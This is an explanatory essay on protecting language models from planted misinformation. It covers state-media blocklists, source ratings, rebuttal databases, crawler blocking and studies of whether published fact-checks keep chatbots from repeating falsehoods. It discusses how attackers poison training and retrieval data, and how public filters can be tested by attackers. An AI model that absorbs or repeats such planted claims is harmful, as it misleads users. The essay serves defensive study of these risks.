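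Website owners can act earlier by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and looking for repetitive comments. WordPress's developers alone could make a large difference, because their software runs 85.2% of the pages with comment sections. Graf and colleagues installed WordPress with its default settings and found that it accepted automated comments without a login. Stricter defaults would protect new sites, but owners of existing sites would still have to change their settings. Requiring registration would also deter some readers from commenting.

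Some developers, including Tilde and the makers of Olmo 3, publish their filters. Outsiders can then check and criticise the filters, but an attacker can also test planted text against them before posting it.

### What blocklists cost small languages

Blocking state media would remove little English text, but Li and colleagues found that it supplies a substantial part of the web pages in some smaller languages. Multiplying their figures gives the share of all pages that a developer would lose by blocking government-controlled outlets:

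| Language | Pages from state media | Part of those from controlled outlets | Pages lost by blocking controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |

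A developer who wants a model to write decent Uyghur can't easily give up a tenth of the available pages. Much of the other web text in such languages is of low quality, so edited news articles are probably more useful than their share of pages suggests. A cruder rule that blocked all state media would also remove public broadcasters that publish in Nynorsk, Māori and Scottish Gaelic, though the dataset classes none of these broadcasters as controlled.

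As a compromise, a developer could use a topic filter like Tilde's to keep a government-controlled outlet's pages about football and the weather, which help a model learn the language, and delete its pages about politics. Some political messages would still get through, because governments also put them in entertainment.

Bergmanis and colleagues filtered only Russian text by topic for Tilde's model, on the grounds that people writing in the model's other languages can express a range of views. That may not hold for Serbian, one of those languages, because nearly all of its state media pages come from controlled outlets. Private outlets may supply the missing views, but that needs checking.

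### Who decides what counts as propaganda

Li and colleagues took their labels from State Media Monitor, a database that assesses outlets' funding, ownership and editorial control. When the database relabelled Voice of America's parent agency as controlled in 2025, about 9 million English pages in the dataset changed category, although their text was the same. The new label also covers Radio Free Asia, so a filter that applied it to old pages would treat a Radio Free Asia report from 2015 the same way as an RT report.

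The controlled category also includes Al Jazeera and all the dataset's state outlets from Singapore and South Africa. Li and colleagues stress that they do not judge whether any outlet tells the truth. An outlet's ties to a government, or lack of them, do not determine whether it reports something like an election result accurately.

Waight and colleagues avoid the word "propaganda" because politicians use it to discredit media that oppose them. They use the term "state-coordinated media" instead, which classifies a text by its origin. Outsiders can check origin more easily than slant, but only when somebody has traced the text to its source.

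A developer can also follow the law in choosing which outlets to exclude, as Tilde does for sanctioned outlets. But the law is not always a reliable guide, since the editors of Ruwiki were complying with Russian law when they removed the word "invasion". Publishing the list of exclusions allows outlets to object to their inclusion, but it also allows the operators of the Pravda network to see which addresses to abandon.

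### Ratings and rebuttals for live search

The choice of sources affects answers based on retrieved documents. Li and colleagues asked four models who owned disputed territories and compared their English answers with Wikipedia. Giving the models Wikipedia articles improved agreement in seven of eight tests. Giving them state media reduced agreement in eight of sixteen tests and improved it in two. The comparison favours Wikipedia, which supplied both the articles and the standard of accuracy. Combining state media from all the countries in a dispute made the answers more consistent across languages, but it produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. Balancing the sides in a dispute therefore doesn't remove the need to choose good sources.

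NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) reports a test of two products that the company sells to AI developers. One rates 35,000 news publishers, so that chatbots can ignore those that repeatedly publish false claims or take part in a foreign government's influence operations. The other is a database of false claims with a rebuttal of each. When a question or an answer matches an entry, the chatbot receives the rebuttal and can use it in its answer. NewsGuard gave ten leading chatbots 30 prompts about Russian falsehoods. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods 20% of the time, while a system with both products never repeated them.

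NewsGuard stands to gain from this result. The test was easy because the database already contained rebuttals of the claims, so the system only had to find them. NewsGuard also compared its system with other companies' chatbots instead of with the same model without the products, so the model may account for some of the difference. Even with no failures in 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%.

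In the same announcement, Steven Brill, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, said that the Pravda network had published about 18,000 articles on each of its false claims. This figure also deserves caution. It is close to the network's estimated yearly output of 3.6 million articles divided by the 207 falsehoods NewsGuard had found. If it was calculated this way, the calculation assumes that every article repeated one of those falsehoods.

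DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), who had no product to sell, tested a similar database in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models by macro F1, which gives each of the six ratings equal weight and equals 1 if every answer is right. Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on their own. Given a few summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, the best scored 0.90, and the average gain across models was 233%. The models' own web search helped only moderately, although PolitiFact's articles were online.

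Here too, the database contained the answers, since each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The study shows that models can use a fact-check once they have it, but not that they can judge a claim nobody has checked. It also shows that ordinary web search often fails to provide the same benefit. The six-point scale makes the unaided models look worse than a choice between true and false would. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right on that simpler test.

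Neither product would help much with the Brennick kettle. A database of political falsehoods won't contain the nickel claim, and a rating for Reddit would cover genuine and planted threads alike. If a chatbot used only highly rated publishers, it would avoid the agency's new website, but it would also miss a good small site that nobody has rated.

An AI answer can be wrong even when its source is reliable. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the linked sources failed to support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that users usually get a better answer if they ask a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again. This is his experience rather than a measured effect.

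### Publishers who keep crawlers out

Many reputable publishers are telling AI crawlers not to collect text that could correct false claims. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined websites' robots.txt files and found that 60% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with about 9% of misinformation sites. Newspapers have good commercial reasons to do this, since they may lose readers to chatbots that summarise their stories.

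Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford's Reuters Institute, said in Fast Company that misinformation sites' openness to AI crawlers may do less damage than people fear, because developers filter and weight their data. He is right that most crawled pages never reach a model. But filters can't restore good reporting that publishers have withheld, so a developer would have to pay for it or do without. Publishers could also let crawlers access only their fact-checks, since a robots.txt file can open one section of a site and close the rest.

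### Do published fact-checks protect models?

The best evidence for such an exception comes from Wack and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*. They collected 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabrications from eight documented influence operations, an average of nine per model for each fabrication. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of answers and repeated it in 3%. The remaining 16% would have left a user unable to tell whether the claim was true.

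The researchers then separated the claims by whether at least one fact-checking organisation certified by the International Fact-Checking Network had debunked them. Models rejected 93% of the debunked claims and 76% of the others. Exploratory analyses suggest that the fact-checks influenced models through their training data. When a correction had appeared early enough to be in a model's training data, the model's answers echoed the correction's particular vocabulary. Wack and colleagues conclude that even one published fact-check can lead a model to reject a claim outright instead of hedging.

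The 93% and 76% rates come from different sets of claims. Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that have spread widely, which newspapers and officials may also have denied. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that models reject 95% of famous fabrications and 70% of obscure ones, whether or not anyone has fact-checked them. If 90% of the debunked claims were famous and only 25% of the others were, the rates would be 92.5% and 76.3%. The choice of claims alone could therefore produce the whole gap.

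It could also hide part of the effect. More pages repeat a widely spread fabrication, and fact-checkers may prefer claims that people find believable. Either could make the debunked claims harder for a model to reject. Models' use of fact-checkers' wording is useful evidence because fame alone wouldn't explain it, though a model can learn a fact-checker's phrase from a newspaper that quoted it.

The small number of claims also limits the result's precision. The three averages imply that roughly 18 of the 63 fabrications had a fact-check, so a few unusual ones could noticeably shift the 93% figure.

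A better test asks about the same claim before and after someone debunks it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been doing this since February 2026 with several Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before it published its articles and six afterwards. Every model that had mistaken a fake picture of a Ryanair window for a real one got it right after the fact-check appeared. Two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth as real, while another Gemini model and Grok used Full Fact's article to correct themselves. Grok also corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

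Asking about the same claims rules out differences in fame as an explanation, but other outlets may have published corrections in the same few days, and chatbots' answers vary anyway. Full Fact doesn't report an error rate for all the questions it asked. Google objected that the charity had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. The corrections came within days, so they must have reached the models through search and don't test the training effect that Wack and colleagues propose. Researchers would have to turn search off and compare models whose training data ended shortly before and shortly after a fact-check appeared to test that effect.

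Fact-checks may help people beyond their original readers. Caulfield told NPR that he had seen chatbots use a rebuttal that existed only in Turkish to answer a question in another language.

### When a correction repeats the claim

A fact-check has to repeat the claim it rejects, so a model trained on it could in principle learn the claim but not the denial. For example, training on an article headed "Brennick kettles do not release nickel" makes "nickel" a more likely word after "Brennick kettles".

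The danger probably depends on the kind and amount of text. A real fact-check denies the claim several times, explains where it came from and gives the correct account. It is also a tiny part of a training set that may already contain the falsehood. By contrast, a model trained on thousands of short false statements, each behind the same warning label, is repeatedly trained to write those statements, and the label doesn't include the correct information. If such a model later asserted the statements, that wouldn't contradict the result for published fact-checks.

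The bushfire experiment by Tian and Rizoiu offers a little evidence on training models on corrected posts. These posts were clearly much safer than the false ones, but the numbers are too small to show whether the corrected posts did any harm of their own. The same researchers' work on capital cities also found that a model can start answering direct questions correctly again while still making incorrect decisions.

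*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes training models on fact-checked falsehoods, labelled as false, so that they learn to reject misinformation. The training could instead teach a model to assert the falsehoods. This risk seems greatest for obscure claims, because the labelled example may be the only text on the subject in the training data. Developers who try this should check afterwards whether the model asserts the claims when the prompt doesn't mention the label, and test it on decisions that depend on the facts.

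Fact-checkers are unlikely to write about Brennick's kettle, so Brennick may have to commission a laboratory test and publish the result itself. A chatbot that searches for the nickel claim could then find at least one page that contradicts it. A well-designed chatbot would also mention that the kettle's seller published the page. A repeat of the test by an independent consumer magazine would be a better source.
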